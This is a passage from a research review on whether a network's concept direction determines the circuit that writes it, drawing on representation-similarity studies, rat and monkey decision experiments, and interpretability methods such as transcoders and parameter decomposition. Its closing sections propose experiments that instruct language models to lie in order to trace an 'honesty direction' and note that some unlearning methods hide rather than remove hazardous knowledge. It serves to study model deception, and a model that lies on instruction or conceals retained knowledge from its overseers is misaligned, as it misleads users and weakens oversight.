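Even a very high similarity between two networks' representations may reflect only part of what the networks compute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that a linear function could compute and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both well enough to classify new inputs perfectly. In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in activations, and the hard one only about 5 percent.

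This can badly distort comparisons. Suppose a network stores the easy feature as 3 or −3 in one unit and the hard feature as 1 or −1 in another. If the features are independent and each takes its two values equally often, their variances are 9 and 1. Another network that computes only the easy feature can then account for 90 percent of the first network's variance, while one that computes only the hard feature can account for 10 percent, even though each computes one of the two features.

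Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. They measured how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, then compared these measurements across networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. When each network learned several features, the representations of networks trained on hard features were less similar to one another than to those of networks trained on easy features. So the networks with the most similar representations were not the ones that computed the same thing.

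Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons why easy features take up more of the variance than hard ones. First, networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Second, a nonlinear feature can have several representations that no linear map converts into one another, as in the two families of XOR networks. Its variance is then spread over more dimensions, and different networks spread it differently. They report similar biases in transformers and image networks.

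The pattern could also make the congruity score misleading. Suppose the networks in one family all resemble each other, while those in another resemble the first family more than they resemble each other. Networks in the first family are then always closer to their own family, so p = 1, and networks in the second are always closer to the other family, so q = 0. The congruity is 1 − |1 + 0 − 1| = 1, the same as for two networks with identical algorithms.

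The 0.92 within one of the language-model families implies that, in about half of all comparisons, a model was closer to one of a different size than to its own variant. That could mean the models' representations are interchangeable, or that p was high and q was low. Reporting the two shares separately would show which explanation is correct.

A more flexible comparison than a linear map might recover features that different networks store in different ways. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two representations can appear different under a restricted map and identical under a more expressive one. They also prove that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they contain the same information about any task that depends only on the input. But knowing that two representations contain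 the same information doesn't tell us how either network uses it. A very flexible map can also compute the feature itself, which is why Sutter and colleagues could align almost any algorithm with a network.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of the dissociation between representation and computation. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers, such as adding an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 to get an encrypted 5, without decrypting them. The intermediate values look meaningless to anyone without the key, but the calculation is systematic. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this method is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar practical limits may push real networks towards simpler representations.

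They also consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word because the differences in variance reflect real differences between the features, and they have some sympathy with it. The easy feature does affect the network's output, and the network trained on both features resembles the easy-only networks because it shares a computation with them. High similarity can therefore be good evidence that two networks share part of an algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence that they share all of it, because a part that accounts for 5 percent of the variance can differ completely and barely change the score. Researchers who already suspect that a hard feature exists can look for it with a labelled probe, but a general comparison of activations is likely to miss it.

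## What has neuroscience found about one neural code with several possible circuits?

Neuroscientists also find directions in activity and ask which connections produce them. In the activation space of many neurons' firing rates, a variable such as the accumulated evidence for turning right is often encoded along a line. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, write that finding the matching structure in the connections remains difficult. It is easiest in systems like the fly's navigation circuit, where the geometry of the activity mirrors the physical layout of the neurons.

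Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed early on that very different circuits can produce almost the same activity. They simulated a circuit from the lobster's stomach nervous system, in which three types of neuron fire in turn. They gave each of its seven synapses five or six possible strengths, used five or six versions of each neuron, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations. In 452,516 of them (2.2 percent), all 15 features of the rhythm that they checked, such as the length of a cycle, fell within the ranges measured in 99 lobsters.

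Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range and still be part of a working circuit. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. The rhythm therefore tightly constrains one synapse and barely constrains any of the others individually, although it excludes most combinations of strengths. The simulations show which circuits are possible, not which ones lobsters have. Nowotny and Rabinovich question in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built.

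### Rats that follow two rules

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, studied a case much closer to a concept direction. A rat hears 1.3 seconds of very short tones, about 40 per second. Each tone comes from the left or the right and is high or low. A cue before each trial tells the rat which of two rules applies. Under the location rule, the rat should turn towards the side with more tones, regardless of pitch. Under the pitch rule, it should turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low, regardless of location. The same sounds can therefore require opposite responses.

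Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven trained rats. While the tones played, the activity that predicted the rat's choice moved along an almost straight line, the choice axis. Its direction differed by only 1.6 degrees on average between the two rules. The activity still clearly reflected irrelevant tones, but they had little influence on the choice. Earlier results from monkeys performing a similar task with moving coloured dots were much the same.

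So there is one direction for the choice, and something determines which tones get written onto it. What could that be?

### Three ways to ignore a tone

Pagan and colleagues assume that the choice axis is a line attractor. Between tones, activity can rest anywhere on the line, which lets the rat remember the evidence so far. If a tone pushes the activity off the line, it drifts back, and may move along the line as it does so. For small pushes, the total movement along the line is

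**s**·**i**,

where the input vector **i** is the push from the tone and the selection vector **s** describes how the network's recurrent connections, through which its neurons influence one another, turn that push into movement along the line.

Suppose activity has two dimensions. The first coordinate is position along the choice axis, and the second is distance from it. The second coordinate fades to zero, and each unit of it adds k to the first as it fades, so **s** = (1, k). If k = 1 and a tone pushes the activity by (0.5, 0.5), the position on the choice axis changes by 0.5 immediately and by another 0.5 as the activity settles, for a total of 1.

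The table shows three networks that respond to a relevant tone in exactly this way. Each uses a different method to reduce the effect of an irrelevant tone to 0.

| Tone | Input vector | Selection vector | Movement at once | Movement after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, in all three networks | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Irrelevant, direct input modulation | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
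| Irrelevant, indirect input modulation | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Irrelevant, selection-vector modulation | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first two methods, the rule changes the input, either along the choice axis (direct) or at right angles to it (indirect). In the third, the input stays the same and the rule changes how the recurrent connections process it.

Real networks can mix these methods. Let Δ stand for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two. Then, for any input and selection vectors,

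Δ(**s**·**i**) = **s̄**·Δ**i** + Δ**s**·**ī**.

Splitting Δ**i** into a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it gives three terms, one for each method. For example, suppose that a relevant tone has the same vectors as before, but an irrelevant one has **i** = (0.25, 0.5) and **s** = (1, −0.5). The irrelevant tone's effect is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the total difference is again 1. The change in input contributes (1, 0.25)·(0.25, 0) = 0.25, and the change in selection vector contributes (0, 1.5)·(0.375, 0.5) = 0.75. In this network, 25 percent of the difference therefore comes from direct input modulation and 75 percent from selection-vector modulation.

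Because the equation is an identity, every network that performs the task and fits the assumptions must be some combination of the three. (If the choice axis turns when the rule changes, as one group found in another part of the monkey brain, the equation has a fourth term.) But Pagan and colleagues point out that different circuits can implement the same combination.

All three are writing mechanisms, since they determine how a tone gets onto the choice axis, but they could occur in different places. Selection-vector modulation has to happen within the region that makes the decision. Input modulation could happen earlier, in the areas that process sound or between those areas and the decision region.

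### What the rats revealed

We can test for direct input modulation by measuring the gap between the relevant and irrelevant effects immediately after a tone. In the table, this gap is already 1 with direct input modulation, but it is 0 with the other two methods and grows only as the activity settles. Pagan and colleagues could measure it in the recordings because they knew exactly when each tone occurred.

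The same difference should appear in behaviour, because the effect of a tone played just before the rat commits to a choice has no time to settle. With direct input modulation, the rat can ignore an irrelevant tone even at the last moment. With the other two mechanisms, a last-moment tone has the same influence whether or not it is relevant, so the rule should matter less for late tones than for early ones.

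Rats that all performed well differed considerably on both measures. Even within one rat, the result for location did not predict the result for pitch. Across the seven rats and two kinds of evidence, the slopes of the neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73. The theory predicts a negative correlation because a gap that grows after each tone makes the rule's influence shrink towards the end of the trial. Shared noise is an unlikely explanation, because Pagan and colleagues used tones from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one.

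The experiment used a small sample of seven rats, however, and the 14 points are not independent because each rat supplies two. For location or pitch alone, the correlation was −0.71, with weak evidence (P < 0.1). The test also can't distinguish indirect input modulation from selection-vector modulation, and recurrent activity that settles faster than the recordings can resolve would look like direct input modulation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that rats differ in how quickly the rule takes effect, but it doesn't show whether the rule acts on the inputs or on the recurrent processing.

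### Why earlier recordings could not settle it

Mante and colleagues, who ran the monkey experiment, had trained recurrent neural networks on the same task and found activity that resembled the monkeys'. The networks appeared to use selection-vector modulation, which became the leading hypothesis for the brain.

When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 such networks, most ended up close to pure selection-vector modulation. But when they altered trained networks to use any combination of mechanisms they chose, the averaged activity still looked like the recordings. Training had found only a narrow range of the possible solutions, so the resemblance between trained networks and monkeys was poor evidence that monkeys also relied mainly on selection-vector modulation.

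Irrelevant evidence can leave a visible trace even when the inputs change, though many researchers had taken that trace as a sign that the inputs were not changing. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) explain how this happens in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*. Input modulation only has to change the part of the input that lies along the selection vector, so the rest can remain visible. In the table, direct input modulation leaves the second coordinate of the tone at 0.5 under both rules.

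Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found the same ambiguity when they fitted models directly to the monkey recordings. A model that could change only its inputs between rules fitted about as well as one that could change only its recurrent dynamics, and both fitted much better than a model that could change neither. Both also fitted the activity of an artificial network whose inputs were known to stay fixed, although the changing-inputs model needed suspiciously fine-tuned settings. In simulations, the changing-dynamics model often amplified a small push to the activity for a while, whereas in the changing-inputs model the push died away.

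Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign of the mechanism in the network's activity. They started with networks whose connections have rank one, meaning that the connection from unit j to unit i has strength mᵢnⱼ. These connections take one weighted sum of the units' activity, with weights **n**, and feed it back along one direction, **m**. The selection vector in such a network always points along **n**, so the rule can't change its direction, and only input modulation is possible.

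Selection-vector modulation needs at least one more step. The input first sets an intermediate variable, which then drives the decision, and the rule can switch the second step on or off without changing the input. If the first step has strength 1 and the second has strength 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, the tone's effect is 1 × 1 = 1 under the first rule and 1 × 0 = 0 under the second. The intermediate variable should appear as activity in an extra dimension, rising after the tone and then falling. Across 3,892 trained networks, the amount of activity in such extra dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection-vector modulation.

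This sign isn't reliable in general. Zhang and colleagues also constructed two networks with identical activity, one using input modulation and the other selection-vector modulation, so no measure based on activity alone can distinguish them. The researchers think their measure worked in trained networks because most of the activity there served the task, which is unlikely to be true of the brain. They conclude that researchers probably have to combine recordings with perturbations and knowledge of the connections.

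### Fitting a small circuit to the activity

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, take a more optimistic view of what activity can reveal. They trained a recurrent network of 50 units on the monkeys' task and then looked for a circuit of eight nodes that could account for its activity. Two nodes represent the rules, four represent the stimuli (left motion, right motion, red and green), and two represent the choices. If x is the activity of the nodes, the model is

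y = Qx,  dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w_rec x + w_in u),

where y is the activity of the 50 units, u is the input, w_rec contains the connections between the nodes, and each column of Q is the direction in the large network that corresponds to one node. The small circuit must also give the right answers. The fit uses the large network's activity and outputs but not its connections.

The fitted circuit explained 96 percent of the variance in activity and was easy to understand. Each stimulus excites the matching choice, and each rule inhibits the stimuli it makes irrelevant. For instance, the motion rule's node inhibits the red and green nodes.

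Langdon and Engel then checked this against the real connections, W. If the small circuit is right, QᵀWQ should equal w_rec, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. They also changed W in ways that corresponded to changing a single connection in the small circuit. As the small circuit predicted, weakening the inhibition from the motion rule to the colour nodes let colour influence the large network's choices under the motion rule, and weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice made the network choose right less often under the colour rule.

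This is strong evidence that activity can reveal a mechanism, given a suitable model. The ten best of 100 fits to the same network also had almost the same connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. But that shows only that the solution is unique among eight-node circuits of this type. Other kinds of model might fit the activity just as well, as Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found with the monkeys.

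The choice of model also affects which directions researchers find. In the monkey recordings, Langdon and Engel's method found directions along which the irrelevant stimulus was suppressed, whereas earlier methods had found little suppression. When they removed the connections between their model's nodes, most of the suppression disappeared. They couldn't perturb the monkeys' neurons to test which directions affected choices, but suppression was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, as expected if suppression helps them choose correctly. In the artificial network, pushing activity along the small circuit's motion direction affected choices, while an equal push along a direction from a linear decoder had little effect.

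Some of the disagreement over mechanisms may also come from describing the same circuit at different levels. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks, which fell into three clusters with different balances of excitation and inhibition, but all of them used suppression. The networks also showed selection-vector modulation, which Langdon and Engel regard as a description of the same inhibitory circuit, valid for small changes in activity.

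### The activation function can change the circuit

Training can also produce solutions other than suppression. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained networks on the same task with three activation functions: ReLU, the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. They fitted small circuits to the ten best networks of each type, with and without a constraint that made each unit purely excitatory or purely inhibitory.

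The ReLU and sigmoid networks suppressed irrelevant stimuli. The tanh networks pushed the units for irrelevant stimuli so close to their maximum output that further input hardly changed it. The two methods give the same answers for ordinary stimuli but not for very strong ones. For example, if a rule adds −2 to the input of an irrelevant ReLU unit, a stimulus of strength 1 gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, but one of strength 3 gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the unit responds to a stimulus it should ignore. If a rule adds 3 to the input of an irrelevant tanh unit, its output is already 0.995, and even a very strong stimulus can't raise it above 1.

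When Tolmachev and Engel tested stimuli stronger than any in training, the irrelevant stimuli did influence the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not the tanh networks. The network types also differed in their ordinary activity, so a full recording would give some indication of the circuit in this case. Knowing that a network has a direction for its choice would give a researcher no reason to expect suppression rather than saturation, unless they also knew the activation function.

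### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can calculate an artificial network's input and selection vectors from its weights, as Pagan and colleagues did. They can also change any connection and rerun exactly the same input. Zhang and colleagues' two networks with identical activity would therefore be easy to distinguish.

Knowing every weight in a network doesn't guarantee that researchers will interpret its circuit correctly. Mante and colleagues knew all the weights in their networks, but they analysed the total input to each unit instead of its firing rate. According to Pagan and colleagues, that analysis can't detect input modulation, so every network would have appeared to use selection-vector modulation.

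The distinction between changing a computation's input and changing how the network processes that input also applies to language models. An instruction to lie might change what earlier heads write, or how later layers turn the same information into a value on the honesty direction. But the two-dimensional mathematics doesn't transfer directly. A transformer has no line attractor to settle onto while it processes a token, so the closest counterpart to settling is the passage through later layers. The effect of a small push also depends on the prompt, so there is no single selection vector for the whole model.

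A circuit found in one rat may not exist in another. Copies of a language model all have the same weights, so the comparable question is whether separate training runs produce the same circuit. Results from the recurrent networks suggest that they often will if the architecture and training method stay the same, but that even changing the activation function can lead to a different circuit.

These networks were also small and learned a single task. Eight nodes accounted for 96 percent of the variance in Langdon and Engel's artificial network, but the corresponding directions accounted for only 11 and 7 percent in the two monkeys. A language model does many things at once and is probably more like the monkeys in this respect, so a small circuit could explain its refusals well but leave most of its activity unexplained.

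## Which experiments could show whether a direction fixes its mechanism?

Researchers can test directly whether a concept's direction fixes its mechanism in an artificial network, because they can retrain the network from scratch as often as they like, which they can't do with a rat's brain.

An experiment on a single network can show which mechanism that network has, but not whether the direction fixes the mechanism, because that depends on what other networks with the same direction do. One pair of networks with the same direction and different circuits is enough to show that the direction doesn't fix the mechanism, and the two agreement detectors are such a pair. They are hand-built, so it is still unclear how often training produces pairs like them.

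Agreement between trained networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. If 20 independently trained networks share a direction and all have the same circuit, up to 14 percent of such networks could still have a different one (at 95 percent confidence). With 60 networks, the limit is 5 percent. Researchers also need networks without the direction for comparison. If 18 out of 20 networks with the direction use one circuit, and 18 out of 20 without it use the same circuit, then knowing the direction doesn't help predict the circuit, and the data or the architecture probably explains the agreement.

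### Which evidence supports which claim?

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its three rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The first three claims below correspond to the rungs, and the other two need additional evidence.

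| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Honesty is decodable along v | A probe that works on new examples |
| Moving along v makes the model lie on prompts like these | Steering on a sample of such prompts |
| In this conversation, the model would have told the truth if the value on v had been lower | A rerun of the same conversation with only that value changed |
| These heads are the mechanism that writes v | Proof that v needs them, and tests that rule out other routes |
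| v fixes the mechanism | A comparison of many networks |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the third claim, because anyone with the weights can rerun the conversation. It is harder to show that the change along v altered only honesty.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Strength was judged by each claim's verbs, such as "encodes", so some of these claims may only be loosely worded.

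### Five designs and their predictions

| Design | If v fixes the mechanism | If v narrows it | If v leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the candidates disagree | Every network behaves like the same candidate | Some candidates never occur | Every candidate occurs |
| Patching each path with v held constant | The same paths lead to and from v in every network | The paths fall into a few groups | The paths vary as much as between networks with different directions |
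| Many training runs | Networks with matching directions have matching circuits | They have one of a few circuits | Matching directions don't make matching circuits more likely |
| Forcing the direction, or blocking its usual circuit | Forced runs converge, and a blocked direction doesn't return | There are a few possible routes | The direction returns by almost any route |
| Networks built to share v | Nobody can build two with different mechanisms | Only some candidates can write v | Every candidate can write v |

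One experiment is to test the model on inputs for which the candidate mechanisms predict different outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small model of Python code that has to close either a flat list or a nested one. It traced a circuit that averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. A circuit that averages should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, while a circuit that counts should not.

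The model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that the ordinary models average too, although other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. The control is an equally unusual input, such as a long flat list, for which all the candidate mechanisms would produce the same output. The test can still mislead if a network contains both mechanisms and the unusual inputs activate one more than the other. Researchers have run parts of this test on truth directions, using negated statements and false contexts.

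**Patching each path with v held constant.** Suppose that changing "answer honestly" to "lie" in a prompt lowers the score of the true answer by 10. The experimenter repeats the change but resets the activation's projection onto v to its value c from the honest run:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + cv.

If the score now falls by only 2, the other 8 points of the original drop depend on the change along v, and the 2 must come from a route that bypasses v. Patching one connection at a time then shows which paths lead to v and which later components respond to it.

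As a control, the experimenter should hold constant another direction along which the activations vary just as much. Self-repair can hide a path, and later layers may write the concept again after the reset. Normalisation can also make the results misleading. In the toy model of truth, normalisation creates the signal, so holding the value constant before that step would change nothing. Cheng and colleagues traced the paths that lead from refusal vectors, and Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention weights fixed while patching. Tracing both sides of one concept direction in this way is a proposal.

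Researchers could compare a concept's direction across many training runs. Separately trained networks use different coordinates, so researchers would first have to map one network's activations onto another's. They should allow only rotations and reflections in this map and fit it on text unrelated to the concept, because a map fitted to the concept itself could make any two directions match.

Heads in different networks have no shared numbering, so the experiment has to compare what the components do. It also has to measure noise, because a search can find different circuits in the same network, as Makou and colleagues' search did. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small-scale version of this design, five runs of a three-layer truth model produced two different routes. The same experiment for honesty in language models is still a proposal.

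Researchers could add a term to the training objective that rewards a network for representing honesty along a chosen vector v at a chosen layer. The choice of vector should matter little, because a transformer can rotate its residual stream without changing its function. Any effect on the circuit would come mainly from requiring the concept to lie on a single line at that layer. As controls, researchers would train networks with a different vector and networks without the added term. They would also need to ablate v to check that the model uses it, because the model might learn a side circuit that satisfies the added term but has no effect on its answers.

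The reverse experiment is to delete the usual circuit and continue training. If the direction comes back through other heads, it doesn't determine which components implement it. If the direction doesn't come back, the network may have had too little capacity or training, so the control is to delete equally important heads unrelated to honesty.

Penalising the behaviour instead of deleting the components could hide the old circuit rather than remove it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to do this with hazardous knowledge. To find a new circuit, researchers could adapt the method in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which traces only the difference in computation between a base model and a reasoning model.

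Both experiments are proposals. The closest existing result is that the toy model of truth can form its direction whether its attention is fixed or learned.

Networks built to share a direction are now mainly useful for testing the methods, since the agreement detectors already settle the general question. Sun and Toneva's hand-written list checkers provide a ground truth for whole algorithms. A proposed harder test would use pairs of full language models. Researchers could make 40 copies of one model, give half of them an MLP with circuit A and the other half an MLP with circuit B, and ask analysts who don't know which is which to sort them. An analyst who guessed would get 27 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

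An analyst who sees only the values on v should do no better than guessing. If they do better, the copies must differ in a way the builders didn't intend.

### Attribution graphs and transcoders

Most of these designs need a way to identify the mechanism in a given network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its output on one prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, often transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

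*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by a weight, so a feature with activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target. To study a concept direction v, a researcher could make the projection onto v a target and list the features that contribute most to it.

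These graphs can describe a mechanism that the model doesn't have. A transcoder learns from an MLP's inputs and outputs, which are the same for circuits A and B when the bits are ordinary. If the bits usually agree, the pressure to keep few features active favours features that fire when the bits differ, as in circuit A, even if the MLP contains circuit B.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a related problem in a language model with 67 million parameters. They replaced all four of its MLPs with transcoders trained to preserve the model's output. The error rose by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the output of the earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the output of earlier transcoders failed when they received the original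 model's activations instead. The transcoders seem to have learned to work with one set of inputs instead of copying what each MLP does.

Researchers can correct for what the transcoders miss by adding an error term for each input, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoders' output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this when it traces circuits in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The correction restores the original output, but the error term remains unexplained.

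### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. It therefore needs no substitute model and works directly on the weights, where circuits A and B differ. In the first version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), each piece was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads the activation along one vector and writes along another.

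The method looks for pieces of which only a few matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the others, not just all of them, should leave the output unchanged. For example, suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to a word's score. Removing either one changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would miss their effects.

Bushnaq and colleagues made this requirement stricter by searching for the most damaging combination. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raises this to 0.895, because many of the pieces that favour other words are gone. Four of the six carry information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb. The probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers kept those six and searched for the worst way to weaken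 the others, so the six may not be the complete, simple circuit they appear to be. A larger circuit of 150 pieces kept the probability at 0.443.

Cheng and colleagues tested their refusal circuits by resetting everything outside the circuit at once, so the circuits might have similar omissions despite a faithfulness of 0.85. It would also be useful to search for combinations of outside components that do damage when reset.

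In the same model, Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that produce "his" after "The prince lost". When they ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model also predicted "his". They suggest that the model may treat male pronouns as the default and write a signal mainly for female ones. A difference in means between the two sentences would give a gender direction whether the model writes a signal for one gender or both, so finding that direction would not show which it does.

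Parameter decomposition doesn't yet identify a unique set of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it several times on the same model and compared each vector with its closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. They suspect that many equally good decompositions may exist. Researchers comparing two networks therefore need to decompose each one several times, or they may mistake differences between runs for differences between circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues' main decomposition also failed badly under longer searches for damaging combinations.

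### Training for readable weights

Gao and colleagues trained models with most weights forced to zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections. These models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same error on the training task.

In one of these models, the researchers could trace everything that writes and reads a concept direction. The model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP writes a positive value to one entry of the residual stream for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 then copies this value to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

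*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the non-zero weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. But forcing most weights to zero may favour some mechanisms over others, so a sparse model doesn't show which circuit an ordinary model would learn. Gao and colleagues have early results from training a sparse model to match the activations of an existing model. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

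### If individual neurons are meaningful

Ordinary models may be more readable than most researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata stresses that the number depends on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as one job.

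A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that make them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases, although its inputs seem to mix unrelated topics. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

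This could narrow the candidates for a writing mechanism considerably. Each MLP neuron adds its activation a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to v is

a(w·v).

Researchers can calculate how much each neuron before v contributes along v by multiplying its activation by w·v, so a neuron with activation 4 and w·v = 0.5 contributes 2. They can then rank the neurons by how much their contributions differ between honest and lying runs, and examine what the top ones respond to. If those neurons respond to instructions to lie but not to whether the answer is false, the fact-comparing mechanism becomes much less likely.

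A meaningful set of neurons also removes some of the ambiguity about which directions to use to describe the activations. Many sets of directions can describe the residual stream equally well, but an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is a reason to prefer the neurons over an arbitrary rotation of them.

The ranking leaves out attention heads, so it would miss the head in the toy model of truth, which writes nothing along v. It may also include too many neurons for a short explanation. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from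 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

### A worked test for honesty

Suppose researchers want to know what writes the honesty direction in a chat model. This proposal uses inputs on which three candidates disagree:

- An instruction marker writes a signal whenever the prompt asks for a lie.
- A fact comparison writes a signal whenever the answer contradicts what the model knows.
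- A deliberate-lie detector writes a signal only if both are true.

In the usual examples the answer always matches the instruction, so the researchers write the answers themselves and pair each instruction with both kinds of answer. They measure the projection onto v at the last token of the answer, because the model can't compare an answer with the facts until it has processed the answer. They then rescale the projections so that the averages for the two usual combinations are 0 and 1.

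| Instruction | Answer | Instruction marker | Fact comparison | Deliberate-lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | True | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | False | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie | True (average p) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be honest | False (average q) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The test needs about 1,000 facts that the model reliably gets right. The researchers use 200 to choose the layer and compute v from the two usual combinations. They test the other 800 in all four combinations, for a total of 3,200 runs. Even if the values within each combination have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap between the usual averages, the 95 percent margins for p and q are only about ±0.1.

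The researchers fix the decision rule before they look at the results:

- If the whole interval for p is above 0.8 and the whole interval for q is below 0.2, v behaves like an instruction marker.
- If the intervals are the other way round, it behaves like a fact comparison.
- If both are below 0.2, it behaves like a deliberate-lie detector.
- Any other result means a mixture or a mechanism that nobody listed.

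A pure instruction marker would pass its test about 96 percent of the time, while an equal mixture of the first two mechanisms would give p = q = 0.5 and almost never pass. Yang and colleagues found that failed lies fall on the lying side, which suggests that p is high but gives no information about q.

The researchers should use at least 20 wordings for each instruction, some without the word "lie", or they may find only a detector for that word. If the results vary a lot between wordings, the margins will be wider and the test will need more wordings. Questions about invented countries are another control, because a fact comparison should give no signal when the model has no facts to compare. The results could also reflect surprise, since a false answer is unexpected after a request for honesty, as is a true one after a request to lie. A response to surprise would shift p and q by similar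 amounts, so the difference between them is more reliable than either value alone.

These results would identify the kind of mechanism in one model. To find out whether the direction fixes the kind of mechanism, the researchers would repeat the test on 60 separately trained small models whose honesty directions match once their activation spaces are aligned, and on another 60 whose directions don't. Fine-tuning 60 copies of one model would take less compute, but Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions of existing neurons, so the copies would probably share much of their circuitry.

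If all 60 matching models have the same kind of mechanism and the others vary, the direction fixes the kind of mechanism in at least 95 percent of such models. If two kinds occur among the matching models and the third occurs only among the others, the direction narrows the possibilities. If the mix is the same in both groups, the direction doesn't help predict which of the three a model uses. Models with the same kind of mechanism may still use different heads and neurons, so the researchers would have to trace the circuits to find out whether the direction fixes those.
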